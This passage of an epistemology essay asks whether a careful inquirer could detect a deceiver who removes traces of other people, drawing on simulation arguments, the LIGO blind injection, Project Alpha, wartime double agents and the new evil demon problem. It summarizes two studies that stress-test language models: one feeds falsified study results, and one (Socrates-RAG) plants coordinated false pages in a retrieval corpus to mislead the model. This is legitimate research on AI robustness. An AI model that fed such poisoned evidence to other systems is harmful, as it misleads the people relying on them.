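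Vazza has to assume that the fabricator is subject to the same physical laws as the inquirer, and in her case that assumption is safe. But her fabricator works among real mountains, which would show no grid, and his work takes only ordinary labour. Lifting a million tonnes of earth ten metres to fill a quarry takes about 10¹¹ joules, roughly the energy in four tonnes of coal. She has no prospect of showing that this was more energy than he had.

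### How much a perfect reasoner could infer

The inquirer may need better reasoning rather than better experiments. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that even Einstein drew far less from his observations than he could have. He says that an ideally rational intelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. It might think of general relativity after one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

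Three is the smallest number of frames that can reveal an acceleration. If the apple's heights in three frames, taken at equal intervals of t seconds, are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its average acceleration is

(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t²

Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could work through, and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. What it can learn is limited. One more bit of data, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Repeated data add nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with a fact carries no information about it. Yudkowsky argues that these limits are much higher than people imagine. Ten bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from about a thousand equally likely ones, and a webcam image contains millions of bits.

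A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that most of those bits are useless for the purpose. A camera with its lens cap on produces as many pixels as one with it off, and the twenty-first frame of a fall adds little information to the first twenty. The frames also fit too many theories. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might carry some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's theory looks worse than these because it requires an enormous mass out of view.

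Two apples falling side by side would seem to count against universal gravitation, since they do not visibly move towards each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment that shut out the wind and other disturbances. According to titotal, who illustrates the problem with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, intelligence cannot replace this kind of experiment. Near the end of the post, titotal reveals that both pictures were computer graphics whose code contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's gravity.

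The two claims are partly compatible. Yudkowsky says that the reasoner would be considering general relativity, whereas titotal mainly denies that the reasoner could have good grounds for believing it. A reasoner can think of a hypothesis without any particular evidence but needs evidence to choose it over its rivals. A better reasoner than the inquirer would have thought of ERASED on the first day and included it in her calculations, but under a total fabrication even she could not have told ERASED from EMPTY.

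A partial fabrication leaves a good reasoner much more evidence. Suppose that hollows left by filled quarries have slightly steeper sides than natural ones, and that each measurement she makes of a hollow is 1% more probable under ERASED than under EMPTY. No one would notice this in a single hollow. But if the measurements are independent, a thousand of them multiply the odds of ERASED by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Odds of nine to one in favour of EMPTY would become more than 2,000 to one in favour of ERASED. To fool her, the fabricator would have to match the statistics of an untouched landscape as well as remove everything that looks like a ruin. The reasoner would also need to know those statistics, which she could learn only by studying erosion herself, since every old hollow might be the fabricator's work.

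### A fabricator who rewrites the result

All of these tests assume that their results stay unchanged, but a responsive fabricator with enough power can change them. Bostrom suggests that simulators could alter instrument readings and data files, edit the brains of people who had noticed something suspicious, or return to a saved state and run events again. He is unimpressed by reports of glitches because hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports in any world, and competent simulators would not let real glitches survive.

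Simulators would also have plenty of warning of such a test. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* discusses a New York Times article that advised against testing whether we live in a simulation, in case the simulators destroyed it in response. The post points out that simulators watching closely enough to notice the discovery could also have read the newspaper. They would know about the experiment years in advance and could correct whatever it was going to measure. They would probably also have seen other simulated civilizations try the same thing.

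A fabricator who can rewind the world can filter out every history in which the inquirer notices a mistake. Suppose he has a 10% chance each year of making a mistake she would notice. The chance of forty years without one is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so a clean record would normally be strong evidence against a fabrication. But if he can restart from the beginning after every mistake, he will need about 68 attempts on average to get through all forty years. If he instead saves the world at the start of each year and reruns only the years with mistakes, he will need to run about 44 years in total on average. Either way, the inquirer who reaches the end is certain to have a clean record, so it is no longer evidence against a fabrication.

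Bruiger (2023), in *A Refutation of the Simulation Argument*, replies that the people inside can strain the simulation by building more powerful computers to examine their world, since the simulators then need more computing power to maintain the deception. He concedes that the simulators would probably keep up, but if their resources are limited, it matters how much computation the people inside can force them to do. Bostrom (2003) acknowledges a similar difficulty. Simulators can usually fill in microscopic details as they like, but not when people build a device that uses those details to produce results they can check.

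Factoring large numbers is a good example. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a machine a very long time, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying. The people inside would have to choose a number whose factors none of them knew, since a simulator who could read their minds would otherwise already have the answer. The simulator would have to find the factors or make the machine fail, and larger numbers would take more work. Bostrom thinks simulators could step in before a civilization used too much computing power, but they would have to disguise the intervention, for instance as a series of ordinary breakdowns.

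Tests that make the fabricator do checkable work are still somewhat useful if his resources are limited, and so are large statistical comparisons like the one with the hollows. Investigators' practical methods for dealing with human deceivers also exploit such limits. The grid test is weaker. It could catch a fabricator who used a crude method and then stopped watching, but one who was still watching could alter the readings of a few observatories.

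None of these tests can expose a fabricator who can change any result and any memory of it. Bostrom notes that simulators could still choose to reveal themselves, for example by making a window appear in the air with a message saying that we live in a simulation. Schwitzgebel and Moore's conclusion about solipsism still holds, because if someone planted Schwitzgebel's memory of losing at chess, then someone besides him exists. The inquirer cannot use this reasoning to find her fabricator, because her records contain no defeat that needs explaining.

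Powers like these would make premise 1 true on its weak reading, but they give little support to the strong reading. The inquirer's fabricator is subject to the same physics as she is and cannot return a valley to a saved state. He could steal a notebook, but she could keep copies. If he could also edit her memory, she would have to doubt that she had ever made the surveys, and her position would be much closer to that of a brain in a vat.

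## Competent inquirers who were deceived

The deceivers on record controlled some of their victims' sources of information and hoped the victims would not use the others. They could not rewind the world or edit anyone's memory. Their cases bear on the strong reading of premise 1, that an agent with limited energy and foresight could keep a competent inquirer in error.

### A false signal in the gravitational-wave detectors

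When two black holes or neutron stars spiral together, they send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze space. LIGO and its partner Virgo look for these waves by using lasers to measure tiny movements of mirrors. LIGO has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, and Virgo has one in Italy. In 2010 nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly. LIGO's analysts had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add false signals to the data, or add none, and keep the answer in a sealed envelope.

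On 16 September 2010 this small team moved the mirrors the way a passing wave would have moved them. Biwer, Barker and colleagues explain in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) that such a movement sets off the same response in a detector's control system as a real wave. Staff at the detectors noticed the signal almost at once. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed it the Big Dog and asked astronomers to point telescopes there.

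The analysts then had to work out how often noise alone would produce such an event. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011), they shifted one detector's record in time against the other's by more than a wave takes to travel between the sites, so any match between the shifted records had to be an accident. A hundred shifts showed only that noise produced such an event less than once in 23 years. They then tried every possible five-second shift on four months of data, equivalent to about 200,000 years of observation, and found five matches at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, any of which might have produced an accident, they multiplied the rate by six to get about one in 7,000 years. All five accidental matches paired the Washington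 detector's record of the false signal with noise in Louisiana.

The deceivers did not control the seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors around the detectors, but these recorded nothing unusual, just as they would have if a real gravitational wave had passed. The telescopes found no afterglow, though they covered only a small part of the sky. The collaboration wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* reports that about 400 people watched in person or by video on 14 March 2011 as a colleague opened the envelope and ended the deception after almost six months.

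The analysts were right that the signal was not noise. The figure of 7,000 years measures only how probable the data would be if noise were responsible. It doesn't help decide between a real wave and a moved mirror, because both predict the same data. The analysts knew the mirror might have been moved and deliberately set that possibility aside. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, one analyst recalls swinging daily between exhilaration and exhaustion.

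If the LIGO and Virgo researchers had calculated the odds, a fake would have looked far more likely than a real signal. Abadie and colleagues give upper limits, at 90% confidence, on how often mergers involving black holes happen. Each limit is roughly the merger rate that would have produced an average of 2.3 detections in the searches so far. Astrophysicists' best estimates of the rate were about a thousand times lower, so the expected number of real detections was only a few thousandths. If the secret team had a 50% chance of planting a signal, a fake was about a hundred times as likely as a real detection. The astrophysical estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but a fake would still have been more likely if the true rate were ten times higher than estimated.

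The secret team also made two mistakes. Its old software used an outdated model of the wave and reversed a sign at one detector. The analysts therefore inferred two black holes in Canis Major, when the team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole in another part of the sky. Neither mistake revealed the fake, because the analysts interpreted the effects of both as facts about the source. The inquirer might do the same with a badly filled quarry and conclude that erosion sometimes leaves oddly shaped hollows.

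LIGO's staff forgot about another planted signal. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) searched LIGO's old public data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce a signal this convincing about once in a billion years. Earlier analysts had missed it because only the Louisiana detector was running, and their software required a match between two detectors. It was not on any list of planted signals.

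Fong and colleagues became suspicious because a burst of noise coincided almost exactly with the merger. They obtained LIGO's non-public record of the commands sent to the devices that push the mirrors, and found the same signal there. Someone had planted it and apparently never documented it. A real wave and a planted one enter the detector's output in the same way, so more analysis of that output could not have settled the question. The team needed the separate record of commands, and an outsider with only the public data would still have had what looked like a very convincing discovery.

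### Two magicians in a laboratory

In 1979 the chairman of an aircraft company gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers. The magician James Randi sent it two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, who pretended to bend metal with their minds. They spent more than 160 hours in experiments, according to the Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*.

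Randi also sent the laboratory a list of precautions and offered his help. He warned the researchers never to let a subject change the procedure. According to the account he published in 1983, he also advised them to put only one object in front of a subject at a time and to mark it permanently. At first the researchers instead laid out several spoons together, with paper tags on loops of string, and the young men swapped the tags. When the researchers measured a spoon again, they compared it with the earlier measurement of a different spoon, so it seemed to have bent.

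Shaw and Edwards adapted their deception to the experiments, and the laboratory helped them. *Project Alpha (hoax)* recounts that they learned what the cameras could pick up and changed their tricks accordingly. When one cameraman proved too observant, they got the laboratory to replace him. They therefore controlled the objects, much of the procedure and some of the recording. Their success ended because of what other people told the researchers, which they could not control.

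The Skeptic's Dictionary reports that the pair fooled the scientists for four years, but the laboratory's director, Peter Phillips, disputes this. In *The Project Alpha Papers*, a collection of documents about the hoax, Phillips (2015) says he changed his approach in the summer of 1981, when he took Randi's advice. By then he had also heard a rumour that the two were tricksters, and he added words such as "apparently" to a paper about their feats. The laboratory then ran experiments under strict controls, saw no psychic effects, and stopped working with the pair in 1982. Randi announced the hoax in January 1983. Phillips has an obvious interest in claiming a shorter period, but his laboratory had already presented two papers on the controlled experiments in August 1982. The scientists seem to have been fooled for about two years, although the hoax lasted longer.

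The new controls stopped the young men from touching the evidence unobserved, and the effects disappeared, even though nobody had confessed or explained the tricks. A believer could reply that psychic powers fail under strict supervision, but adding that condition lowers the hypothesis's prior probability, just as adding motives did for Huemer's brain-in-a-vat hypothesis.

Phillips and his critics disagree about how suspicious the researchers should have been at the start. The writer Martin Gardner thought they should have treated anyone who claimed psychic powers as a likely cheat and used hidden cameras. Phillips answers that this would have been disrespectful and caused trouble with the university committee that protects experimental subjects. He had chosen to let the two subjects show what they could do first and to tighten the controls later. That order is reasonable for exploratory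 work, as long as nobody relies on the early results.

### Germany's agents in Britain

During the Second World War the British security service, MI5, caught nearly all of Germany's agents in Britain and persuaded many of them to work for it. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee decided what these agents would report. Its chairman, J. C. Masterman, later wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". German intelligence relied on the network until the end of the war, and most of the public learned about it only when Masterman published his account in 1972.

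Juan Pujol, a Spanish double agent code-named Garbo, invented 27 sub-agents. In 1942 one of them supposedly lived in Liverpool, where a real spy would have seen the fleet gathering for the invasion of North Africa, so MI5 pretended that he had fallen ill and died, and placed a death notice in a local newspaper. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo told the Germans that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. False radio traffic and dummy landing craft supported the story, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

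The committee could not have done this without feedback. British codebreakers began reading German intelligence's hand ciphers at the end of 1940 and its machine cipher a year later. The committee learned from these messages which reports the Germans believed, what they wanted to know next, and whether anyone outside its control was reporting from Britain. One undetected agent in Kent could have contradicted Garbo. The fabricator likewise needs to know what the inquirer has noticed. If she kept her suspicions out of her notebooks, he would have to guess which traces to remove first.

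The physicist R. V. Jones, who worked in British intelligence during the Second World War, was a keen practical joker. He observed that hoaxes are easy on the telephone, where the victim can only listen, and harder when the victim can check in several ways at once. American analysts later called this Jones's dilemma. They held that deception becomes more difficult as the target has more channels of information but, within limits, more believable as the deceiver controls more of those channels.

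The second half of the maxim explains why Garbo needed so many fictional sub-agents. Suppose a single report multiplies the odds of an attack at Calais by five. Three independent reports would multiply them by 125. If one person wrote all three, the odds should rise only fivefold, because the second and third reports add no evidence. The Germans counted Garbo's sub-agents as separate sources, so each new one he invented made them more confident.

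A truly independent channel is of little use if its owner ignores it. In the summer of 1944 Germany aimed flying bombs at central London, and most of them fell short. Jones proposed that the double agents report the locations of bombs that had flown too far, but with the times of bombs that had fallen short, so that the Germans would reduce the range further. Some of the bombs carried radio transmitters that correctly showed where they came down. The German commander compared the transmitter data with the agents' reports, decided that his agents were reliable, and blamed the transmitters. MI5 had earned that trust over several years by letting the agents send a great deal of true information.

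### When repetition protects an inquirer

Scientists usually respond to a doubtful result by repeating the experiment. This helps if whatever spoiled the first attempt is unlikely to spoil the second in the same way. Martins (2008), in *Replication in the Deception and Convergence of Opinions Problem*, works out what follows for someone who can only read about experiments.

His reader wants to know which of two theories, A and B, is true. An honest, competent experiment supports the true theory with probability a, which is above one half but may be only slightly above it. A proportion e of reports are faulty. Of these, a share h are honest mistakes, which favour either theory equally, and the rest are lies, of which a share d support A. If A is true, the proportion of reports that support it is

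e[h/2 + (1 − h)d] + (1 − e)a

If B is true, 1 − a replaces a.

Suppose that A is true, a is 0.6, and a fifth of reports are faulty. Half of the faulty reports are honest mistakes and the other half are lies in favour of B. Then 53% of reports will support A. The reader would see the same 53% if B were true and a quarter of reports were lies, 92% of them in favour of A. By reading more reports, she could estimate this figure more precisely, but no number of reports would let her distinguish the two worlds.

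Martins then assumes that a second researcher repeats every experiment. If the original was sound, the replicator makes no honest mistakes, because a working procedure already exists. Honest replications can still mislead through bad luck, and dishonest researchers still lie. In the first of the two worlds above, 53.8% of the replications support A, compared with 53% of the original experiments. In the second, both figures are 53%. The reader can therefore identify the true theory by comparing originals with replications, but the gap is so small that she would need about 16,000 pairs of reports to notice it, by Martins's rule of thumb.

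His simulations give similar results. The reader starts out believing that about 20% of reports are faulty. When a is 0.6, reading 200 pairs raises her credence in the true theory to 0.95 at best, and even 10,000 pairs don't give a clear-cut outcome. When a is 0.7 or 0.8, 200 pairs can bring her close to certainty if there is little actual error. Replication therefore works quickly when theories make clearly different predictions, as they often do in physics, and very slowly when the predictions barely differ.

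In this model, replication helps only by reducing honest mistakes. If h is zero, so that every faulty report is a lie, originals and replications support A equally often and comparing them is useless. The inquirer is close to this position because her instruments work and she makes few mistakes. Repeating a survey mainly guards against mistakes, so it would help her little. Even if a hundred colleagues repeated it, they would all be surveying land that the same fabricator had already cleared.

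Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, tested whether language models acting as inquirers would ask to repeat a study when they needed to. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into investigations for models released in 2025. A model proposed a question, designed a study and read the result. It then chose whether to repeat the study, explore another question or draw its conclusions. The program replaced the true result with a plausible one that contradicted the paper, with a probability that Cui could set in steps of 10%. Cui counted a false result as spotted if the model immediately asked to repeat the study.

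The models generally asked for more repetitions as false results became more common, but they were poor at choosing which results to doubt. When Cui showed them the false results separately and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many models were right only about half the time. During an investigation, they sometimes chose to repeat an even smaller share of the false results. Cui suggests that a model becomes less critical when it also has to plan its next step and keep a long story coherent.

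The comparison with guessing makes the models look worse than they were, because they very rarely repeated a study whose result was true. Suppose a model repeats 30% of studies with false results and 2% of those with true ones. The 30% is below the 50% expected from guessing, but the model is 15 times as likely to repeat a study when its result is false, so it can distinguish false results from true ones to some extent. A model might also doubt a result but decide that another question is a better use of its time. Still, the models accepted many false results that they could easily have checked.

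Checking would have been worthwhile because the program falsified results at random. If one result in five is false and each repetition is independent, two false results in a row occur only 4% of the time. Garbo's handlers did not falsify his reports at random, and whenever the Germans asked him to confirm one, he did.

### Looking where the deceiver has not prepared

In their textbook *Security Science (SecSci)*, Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) compare scientific hypotheses with deceptions. Scientists prefer explanations that are simple and easy to test, while a deceiver prefers ones that benefit him, "chosen so that they are hard to test and disprove". They also describe the faith that false beliefs eventually have bad consequences as itself only a theory. Testing takes time and resources, and a deceiver can win if his victim runs out of either. Garbo's story about Calais, for example, had to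 hold up for only a few weeks.

This gives the inquirer a reason to be wary of a convenient explanation that she cannot easily check, especially if someone else may have arranged for her to believe it. The reason is weak in her case because "I am alone" would be hard to test even if it were true, so the difficulty does not suggest that anyone chose the belief for her. Pavlovic and Seidel's comparison is more useful as advice about what to test. A deceiver prepares for the questions he expects, so his victim should look for questions that would have been hard to prepare for.

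*Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) studied this choice of questions with a language model that could search a collection of documents. The study used 48 small invented worlds of archives, vaults and storage rules, so that the model could not answer from memory. In each world, the model first received a provisional notice and several coordinated pages that all supported the same false answer. The collection also contained a sound official record, which the model had to find with at most two searches, each returning three pages. In half the worlds this record gave the answer, while in the other half it only named an archive or a rule that the model had to use in its second search to find the final record.

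One version of the model identified an unsettled assumption that the competing answers depended on and searched for evidence about it. Another wrote ordinary search queries about the topic. Zhao and colleagues also tried two existing methods, RobustRAG and TrustRAG, which weigh or filter the first set of pages without searching further.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the deciding assumption | 45 | 0 | 3 |
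| Ordinary search | 38 | 1 | 9 |
| RobustRAG, no further search | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| TrustRAG, no further search | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Both searching versions solved all 24 of the simpler worlds. In the harder ones, the first version solved 21 and the second 14. Ordinary searches tended to repeat the names in the original question, and so returned more copies of the lie. A search for a specific docket or rule avoided the copies, however many there were, because they did not mention it. The difference between the two versions is modest (the first did better in eight worlds and the second in one). The gap between searching and not searching is much larger, because careful weighing cannot recover the truth when all the evidence comes from the deceiver.

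The experiment made the model's task easier in two ways. Zhao and colleagues gave the model access to a sound record, and they let it answer only if it could cite official records of the right kind. The model therefore did not have to work out which source to trust. A fabricator who could forge the official record would have defeated both versions, and an inquirer has no guarantee that her world contains a sound record.

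She can still make preparation harder by choosing her tests at random. Suppose there are 1,000 places where she might dig, and the fabricator has had time to clear 950 of them. If he can predict which 50 she will choose, he will have cleared those and she will find nothing. If she draws lots, the chance that all 50 are among the cleared ones is about 7%. She would have to dig soon after the draw, because a responsive fabricator could see the result and clear the chosen places. Random choice would have helped Phillips's laboratory too, since Shaw and Edwards could not have prepared a spoon without knowing which one the researchers would pick.

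The inquirer can also intervene directly, as Phillips did when he changed who could touch the spoons. She could build small ruins on remote coasts and return a few years later. If they had vanished much faster than erosion could explain, she would have caught someone removing traces. This would work only if the fabricator mistook her ruins for someone else's. He already leaves her ash and cut stumps alone, so he must be able to tell her traces from other people's, probably by watching her. LIGO could hide its planted signals from its analysts because other people planted them. The inquirer would have to build the ruins and check on them herself, so the fabricator would need to follow only her.

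## Whether the deceived inquirer is justified

An inquirer can reach a false conclusion through careful or careless work. The LIGO analysts who voted to announce the Big Dog had handled their data well, although no gravitational wave had passed. Phillips's researchers went wrong partly because they used tags that anyone could swap. Careless work can also lead to a true conclusion, since a woman who really is alone might believe it only because of a dream. The five-premise argument therefore needs some reason to think that the inquirer's false conclusion counts against her method.

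Epistemologists call a belief justified if it meets the standards for belief, but they disagree about whether those standards concern only a person's reasoning or also her surroundings.

### The new evil demon problem

Suppose the inquirer has a twin in a world that really is empty. The twin has surveyed the same valleys, written the same notes and reasoned in the same way. She also believes she is alone, but in her case the belief is true. If the twin's belief is justified, it seems the inquirer's must be too.

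Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen published a problem of this kind in 1983, using a person whom a demon deceives about everything she perceives. Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, says that Cohen discovered it as a graduate student. Descartes's demon raised the question of whether anyone knows anything about the world. Cohen's assumes that undeceived people do, and raises the question of how their beliefs compare with the victim's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument in three steps:

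1. A deceived person's beliefs are as well justified as those of her undeceived counterpart.
2. She forms them in ways that do not reliably lead to the truth.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

The conclusion contradicts Alvin Goldman's 1979 version of reliabilism, on which a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs in the kind of environment where the person formed it.

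Step 2 is less obvious for the inquirer than for a brain in a vat. Her eyesight is reliable, and when she infers from a lack of tracks that there are no deer in a wood, she is usually right. If the process behind her belief is "concluding that something is absent after a careful search", it is reliable in her world. If it is "concluding that other agents are absent after a careful search", it always fails there. She is a counterexample to reliabilism only on this narrower description. Reliabilists need a principled way to choose between such descriptions, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem.

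Internalists accept the argument. Many of them are mentalists, who hold that justification depends only on a person's mental states, excluding states such as knowing and seeing, which require the world to be a certain way. Egeland (2018) defends this view in *The demon that makes us go mental*. The view is attractive mainly because nobody can point to a step in the inquirer's reasoning that she should have taken differently, since any criticism would apply equally to her twin. Cohen argued that a person whose belief fits his evidence is not responsible for "circumstances beyond his ken".

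One objection to internalism is that it may leave justification with little to do with truth. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz accept this, concluding that reliability has "nothing to do with epistemic justification". But people want justified beliefs largely because they want true ones. An internalist can partly answer the objection in the inquirer's case by pointing out that, in the worked example, about nine in ten of the people with her field notes are alone, so her reasoning works for most of them even though it fails in her case. This defence depends on the example's priors being reasonable.

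### Reliable in some other world

Some reliabilists deny that the victim's beliefs are justified. Ernest Sosa called this response heroic. Its defenders usually grant that the victim is rational but say that internalists have confused rationality with justification. Most reliabilists instead try to show that the victim's methods are reliable in some other setting that matters more than her own.

In 1986 Goldman proposed to judge a process by its reliability in normal worlds, meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. People generally believe that inhabitants leave traces and that nobody removes all the traces, so the inquirer's belief would be justified. But this verdict would depend on what people happen to believe, and if most of them believed that zookeepers hide from us, the same belief would be unjustified. Pollock and Cruz asked whether normal worlds would contain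 wizards if enough people believed in witchcraft.

Goldman gave up the idea two years later, partly because of an example he credited to Cohen. In some possible world, clairvoyance might work by waves, as hearing does, and people there could surely have justified beliefs through it. But the theory implies that they could not, because clairvoyance is not reliable in normal worlds.

Another proposal is to judge a process by its reliability in the actual world. The clairvoyants are a problem for this proposal too. It also makes the inquirer's justification depend on something nobody knows. Archaeologists can reliably infer from a lack of traces that nobody lived on an island, but whether the same inference is reliable for a galaxy depends on whether the zoo hypothesis is true.

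In Tyler Burge's version, justification depends on the conditions in which a perceptual system acquired its ability to represent things. A person's eyesight developed among real objects, so it still supports her beliefs after someone puts her brain in a vat. Graham agrees with this verdict but thinks Burge has not explained why reliability in one environment should justify beliefs in another. Scottish banknotes would buy coffee in Glasgow, but that does not make them worth anything in a New Jersey café.

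Graham's own account starts from functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts did so, and that history determines what counts as a heart working normally. He thinks perception has the function of reliably producing true beliefs. He then distinguishes grades of warrant, his term for justification in a broad sense:

- Grade one requires that perception is working normally.
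- Grade two adds that the person is in normal conditions.
- Grade three adds that the belief is true as a result.
- Grade four adds that she would not easily have formed a false belief.

A brain in a vat can have grade one but none of the others. If we extend the scale from perception to inference, the inquirer has grade one and her twin has at least grade three. We can then say that the two are equal in one respect and still explain why the twin's position is better, but "justified" no longer has a single meaning. Goldman drew a similar distinction in 1988, between strong and weak justification, and Laurence BonJour objected that the victim seems to be just as justified as we are, not merely justified in some weaker sense. Graham can answer that the inquirer and her twin both have grade one in full.

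### An excuse instead of a justification

Timothy Williamson thinks a belief ought to be knowledge, so only knowledge is fully justified. Since nobody can know a falsehood, the inquirer's false belief is not fully justified on his view. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) compares the victim of deception to someone who promises to return a borrowed book and then has it stolen. The borrower did her best and has an excellent excuse, but she still broke her promise.

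Williamson explains why the twins seem equally justified by distinguishing three norms. The primary norm is to believe only what one knows. The second is to be disposed to follow the primary norm, and the third is to believe what someone with that disposition would believe. The deceived inquirer breaks only the primary norm. He thinks people who call the twins equally justified are judging the believer when they should be judging the belief.

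In *Knowledge First*, Williamson (2014) rejects many philosophers' assumption that the victim and her counterpart have the same evidence, because he identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. On his view, an ordinary person's evidence includes the fact that she has hands, but the evidence of a handless brain in a vat does not. He argues that this fits scientific practice, in which the evidence for a theory normally consists of public facts rather than facts about how things seem to scientists.

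Williamson also attacks the idea that justification must be the same in any two cases a person cannot tell apart. In a long series of cases, each may look just like the next to the person, while the first and last look obviously different. If justification were the same in every neighbouring pair, it would be the same in the first case and the last, which is absurd. Internalists can adopt the weaker principle that justification is the same when appearances are exactly the same. Williamson replies that it is then unclear why appearances should matter so much.

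On Williamson's account of evidence, the inquirer's evidence differs less from her twin's than a brain in a vat's does from an ordinary person's. Both women know that they have searched the same valleys and seen no ruins. If the twin also knows that she is alone, she has evidence that the inquirer lacks. But she inferred that she is alone from surveys that both women had, so this extra evidence cannot explain what entitled her to infer it. Williamson could reply that the twin's belief is justified because it is knowledge, whatever evidence she had beforehand. Even so, both women reached their conclusions in the same way, which is what matters for a charge against their method.

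Kelly (2025) defends a compromise in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, a chapter in a volume on Cohen's work edited by Comesaña and McGrath (2025). He agrees that scientific evidence includes publicly known facts that a radically deceived person would lack. But he holds that evidence is not limited to what people know, so even radically deceived people can often have justified beliefs.

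In *A justification for excuses*, Clayton Littlejohn defends the excuse view by comparing belief with action. Littlejohn describes Agnes, who uses force against a real attacker, and Bertrand, who has similar information but uses force against someone who only looks like one. Bystanders ought to help Agnes and stop Bertrand. Bertrand's victim had a right not to be attacked, so Bertrand's act was wrong even though he may deserve no blame. If a justified belief justifies the actions it calls for, Bertrand's belief that he had to use force was not justified either.

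The inquirer might likewise set fire to a valley to clear it for crops, sure that nobody lives there. She might kill a family that the fabricator had hidden, while her twin would harm no one. The fire may be reckless for both women, because a careful inquirer with the credences of the worked example would still think there was about a one in ten chance that other people existed. If so, the difference in outcome does not reveal a difference in justification, even though it is natural to say that the inquirer who kills the family did something wrong and has an excuse.

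Jessica Brown objects that the victim's belief deserves more than an excuse. Littlejohn answers that such an excuse already credits the victim's reasoning. We excuse Bertrand because he reasoned as well as anyone could expect, whereas we exempt infants from blame because they cannot reason well enough to be responsible. Littlejohn adds that the victim is justified even though her belief is not. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel have argued, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that this is impossible because being justified in believing something entails having a justified belief.

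### Skill and situation

Sosa compares a believer to an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it comes from skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Likewise, a belief is apt if it is true because the believer is competent. In later work, which Graham summarizes, Sosa divides full competence into the archer's underlying skill (its "seat"), the shape she is in, and her situation. A drunk expert has the skill but is in bad shape, and an expert shooting in unpredictable gusts is in a bad situation.

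The inquirer is skilled, awake and sober, but badly placed. Her belief is adroit but not accurate. She is badly placed only for questions about other agents, since the same skill in the same landscape gives her accurate beliefs about tides and deer.

The difficulty lies in Sosa's account of what makes a shot or belief adroit. He counts a skill as reliable if it would succeed in the actual world, where "actual" refers to the speaker's own world. Graham points out that we could then truly call a brain in a vat justified, but the brain would speak falsely if it called itself justified. The inquirer and an outside observer could disagree in the same way about whether she is justified, without either making a mistake. People who reject this part of Sosa's theory can still use his division between skill, shape and situation.

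None of these philosophers, even those who deny that the inquirer's belief is justified, finds a faulty step in her reasoning. A defender of premise 5 therefore has to rely on the simple reliabilist's point that her method fails where she is. But the same method succeeds for her twin. The failure results from combining the method with a fabricator, and calling the method itself defective would require a further argument.

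### A lifetime of deception

It might matter how long the deception has lasted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who lives normally for thirty years before a demon starts to deceive her. Theories that judge her faculties by the environment that shaped them can say that her beliefs remain justified. They have more trouble with someone the demon has deceived since birth, because her faculties have never worked in any environment she has been in. Michael Bergmann, who defends a theory based on proper function, concedes that only some victims have justified beliefs. For an internalist, the two victims are equally justified if their present mental states are the same.

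The excuse Williamson offers may also weaken the longer the brain has been in the vat. He says the brain may still be disposed to form beliefs that are knowledge, "if we treat its envatment as abnormal". But it is strange to treat envatment as abnormal for a brain that has been in a vat all its life.

The inquirer avoids most of this difficulty even if the fabricator has been deceiving her since she was born. She learned to draw conclusions from missing traces by tracking animals, which he never interfered with, so she acquired her skill in conditions where it worked. The length of the deception matters much less when the deceiver controls one subject than when he controls everything.

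### An inquirer who has had a warning

A deceived person who hears that fabrications are common may no longer be justified in trusting appearances. The inquirer could not learn this from a letter, because the letter would prove that someone else had existed. Suppose instead that she grew up among people who told her that fabricators are common and then sailed away. She now wants to know whether anyone stayed behind. Her twin grew up in the same way, and in the twin's world everyone left.

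An internalist can say that the warning weakens both women's justification equally. A simple reliabilist has more trouble, because the warning does not change how often the twin's method succeeds. To deal with such cases, Goldman's 1979 theory included a second condition, under which a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give the belief up. Taking the warning into account is such a process. Goldman did not mean this condition to include gathering new evidence, so the condition would not count against an inquirer for failing to search the seabed.

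The twin might ignore the warning and go on believing that she is alone. Williamson discusses Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's view that people who ignore evidence against their beliefs have a bad habit but are sometimes lucky enough to keep their knowledge. On this view, the twin may still know that she is alone, which would make her belief fully justified in Williamson's sense. The inquirer, with the same habit, would have neither a justification nor a good excuse. It seems odd to call the twin's belief fully justified when she has ignored a serious warning. This case supports the internalists, or at least supports separately assessing how well a person responds to what she has learned.

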